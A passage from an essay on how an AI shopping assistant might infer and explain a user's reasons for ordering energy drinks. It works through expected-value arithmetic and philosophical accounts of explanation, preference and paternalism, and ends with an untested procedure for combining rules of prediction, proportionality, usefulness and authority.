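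|---|---|---|
| Send a small pack tonight | 10 | −2 |
| Order the crate | 2 | 4 |

The crate has some value even if she has a deadline, because she will drink it eventually. The pack has a negative value if she is ordering out of habit, because she would pay for fast delivery that she doesn't need. The assistant could also ask her first. This costs 1 for the interruption and then lets it choose the better act. If the probability of a deadline is 0.6 and that of a habit 0.4, the expected values are:

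- Pack: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2
- Crate: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8
- Ask first: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 6.6

The assistant should therefore ask, even though it thinks a deadline is more likely. If the probability of a deadline is 90%, the values become 8.8, 2.2 and 8.4, and it should send the pack without asking. With these figures, asking is best when the probability of a deadline is between 12.5% and about 83%.

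This assumes that Dana answers correctly, but people may give a plausible reason, such as a deadline, even when it didn't move them. Suppose she always mentions the report when it is the reason, but also mentions it half the time when she is ordering out of habit. At a probability of 0.6, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) + 0.2 × 4 − 1, or 5.4, barely more than the 5.2 for sending the pack at once. If she mentioned the report in more than about 58% of the habitual cases, asking wouldn't be worth the interruption.

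The assistant can reduce this problem by asking about the difference between the two acts ("Do you need these tonight?") instead of about her motives.

Usefulness is also often a reason to favour psychological explanations. Franklin-Hall discusses the philosopher John Campbell's proposal that we should prefer explanations citing something we can currently change. We can often change what people do by talking to them, but we can't easily do it by adjusting their neurons. Franklin-Hall worries that the proposal makes the right explanation depend on the tools people happen to have. That is a serious objection to a general theory of explanation, but an assistant has to choose among the things it can do. It can tell Dana when the crate will arrive or turn off a reminder, but it can't directly lower the adenosine in her brain. It can still suggest a nap, so a biological explanation is sometimes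 useful too.

This rule's main weakness is that the assistant must already know what each act is worth to Dana, which is much of what it was trying to find out. Rough estimates may be enough, since the advice to ask holds over a wide range of probabilities.

The rule can also be short-sighted. A deadline and a bad night's sleep call for the same act tonight, so an assistant that considered only tonight would never learn which it was. Next week the report will be finished, but Dana may still be sleeping badly. The assistant therefore has to count the value of an answer for later requests. When the probability of a deadline is 0.9, asking leaves Dana worse off by 0.4 tonight. If her answer improved each of her next five orders by 0.1, the total gain of 0.5 would make asking worthwhile. But an assistant can rarely predict what its records will be useful for.

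### Authority

So far, Dana has had little say in how the assistant explains why she wants something. Under a rule of authority, the assistant would ask whether she would accept the explanation and, if she did, whether she would still want the thing.

The best case for this rule is a desire that rests on a false belief. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. His mistake is the only reason he wants to mix it with tonic and drink it. A friend who knew about the petrol would tell him before passing him the bottle. Similarly, an assistant that knows Dana's deadline has moved should tell her before ordering anything.

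People still have other wants after hearing the explanation for them. Suppose the assistant tells Dana that she has tapped yes on every reminder, no matter how many cans she had left. There are four possible outcomes.

| Does she accept that it is a habit? | Does she still want the crate? | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Order it, and treat the habit as one she is happy with |
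| Yes | No | Cancel, and offer to turn off the reminder |
| No | Yes | Order it, and keep the habit only as a guess about what she will do |
| No | No | Cancel, and ask before the next order |

The assistant should decide whether to order tonight based only on her answer in the second column. Whether she accepts the explanation should strongly influence what the assistant remembers and offers later, but it is weak evidence about what caused her request. She could sincerely deny that the reminder matters, just as the stocking shoppers denied that position affected their choice.

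The same cause can also call for different responses in different people. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasts an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving, with a willing one, who is content to do so. The biological explanation could be the same for both. Since people can want something without liking it, understanding a craving won't necessarily end it, and an unwilling addict may need help with the craving more than another explanation.

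Steiner argues that people have preferences about how others model them, including which of their habits should count as real preferences and how to settle conflicts between the things they want. Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar, but would strongly object if an AI concluded that the ideal life was staying at home and eating sugar. Steiner also doesn't want an AI to use the most detailed model possible, because it might imply that people want whatever they do. If Dana said, "Don't take my late-night orders as a sign of what I like," she would be telling the assistant how to interpret her behaviour, which it could not learn from her orders alone.

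An AI has to infer preferences of this kind from what people say and do, as it does with other preferences, and they too can be narrow or conflict with each other. The AI's conclusions may also depend on its starting assumptions. Steiner adds that language models are good at stating such preferences but may not easily change how they model someone in response to a description in words. For example, an assistant might agree to disregard Dana's late-night orders but still be influenced by them.

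A critic could call the authority rule paternalistic. Dana asked for energy drinks, but the assistant consults an imaginary Dana who knows more and may want something else. Adaptive preferences strengthen the objection, because the assistant could easily keep improving the imaginary Dana's circumstances until she wants what it thinks is good for her.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers a partial reply. If someone is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe, and there is no time to warn them, Mill thinks we may hold them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk that the bridge will fail, he thinks we should warn them and let them decide. An assistant ordering drinks nearly always has time to give a warning and is rarely certain that one is needed. It can therefore use the imaginary Dana to decide what to tell the real Dana, and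 then follow the real Dana's instructions.

The assistant still chooses which facts to mention, which gives it some power over what Dana decides. A vivid description of how sausages are made could put someone off their dinner without showing that they were wrong to want it. It would be safer to stick to facts that Dana would treat as reasons, such as the price, the arrival date and the number of cans she has left. If she has heard about the cans and still wants the crate, it would be disrespectful to raise the subject every month. But saying nothing isn't neutral either, because the shop designed its reminder to sell drinks.

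These replies work well for small purchases that Dana can return. They don't settle what an assistant should do when someone insists on a request that could cause serious harm, which depends on more than how to explain the request.

### Where the rules agree and conflict

In easy cases the four rules agree, so the assistant doesn't have to choose between them. Suppose Dana orders energy drinks only on nights before a deadline and has just mentioned a report due tomorrow. The explanation "she has to work late" predicts her orders, contains about the right amount of detail, gives the assistant a reason to choose fast delivery, and is one she would accept.

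Prediction and authority lead to different choices about the monthly reminder. If Dana taps yes every time but says she wants to cut down, her habit is the better predictor, but her wish has more authority, even though she rarely acts on it. The assistant should use prediction to decide what to expect her to do, and authority to decide what to help her do. If it used prediction for both, it would order the crate before she had seen the reminder.

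Usefulness conflicts with the other rules over how much the assistant should find out. Under usefulness, the assistant would ignore the difference between a deadline and a bad night's sleep on a busy night, even though the two predict different orders next week and proportionality would require keeping them separate. Proportionality and authority can also conflict. For example, Dana's orders may depend on a wish to fit in with her team, which she would reject as an explanation.

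Woodward's later version of proportionality seems the best guide for generalising to new requests, provided the assistant also tests its explanations by prediction. A new request comes with new options and circumstances, so the assistant needs to know what the old want depended on. When Dana is travelling, "ordered this brand on the 30th" is too specific to help, and the assistant can't tell from "likes energy drinks" whether she will want any. "Wants caffeine when she has to work late" applies in a hotel in another city as well as in her office.

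The grid experiments suggest why prediction from past behaviour isn't enough. Someone who knows that the triangle is heading for the magenta balloon can predict its route through a grid it has never entered, which isn't possible with only a record of its reactions. But someone who infers the wrong goal will make confident, wrong predictions about new situations. If Dana's orders come from the reminder, an assistant that attributes them to a love of energy drinks may fill her hotel fridge with the drinks. The inferred personas, similarly, fitted people's past choices but barely helped to predict their next ones. An explanation deserves more trust once it has predicted choices that the assistant didn't use to find it.

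Sometimes several explanations fit everything Dana has done but lead to different predictions about a new case. Steiner gives the example of ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine score an unusual meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth scores it at 1,000. An average would strongly favor the meal, but Steiner would give more weight to the low scores, because such a large difference suggests that the meal is outside the range where any of the models is reliable. If Dana is going on holiday, her deadlines and the reminder give no reason to pack energy drinks, her taste for them gives some reason, and withdrawal gives a reason to pack caffeine in any form. The assistant would do better to ask, or to buy one can, than to act on the explanation that predicts the greatest benefit.

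None of these writers proposes a way to combine the four rules. The following procedure is an inference from their arguments, and nobody has tested it:

1. Keep every explanation that the evidence supports, each with its own probability, and describe each in as much detail as makes a difference to what Dana wants.
2. When she makes a request, group together the explanations that call for the same act. Ask her a question only if it could change the act and is worth the interruption.
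3. Tell her any fact that would probably change her mind by her own standards, and then follow her decision.
4. Afterwards, update the probabilities by how well each explanation predicted what she did, and record separately which of her wants she would like the assistant to serve.

On the night of the crate, the assistant would probably need to send only one message: "The crate won't arrive until Thursday. Do you need something tonight?" It could send this without deciding which of the four explanations was right. If Dana answered, "No, Thursday's fine," the deadline explanation would become less likely, but the assistant still couldn't tell whether she was stocking up for her team or had tapped yes out of habit. To find out, it would have to wait for a month when the reminder didn't appear, or when the team had no session planned, and see whether she ordered anyway.
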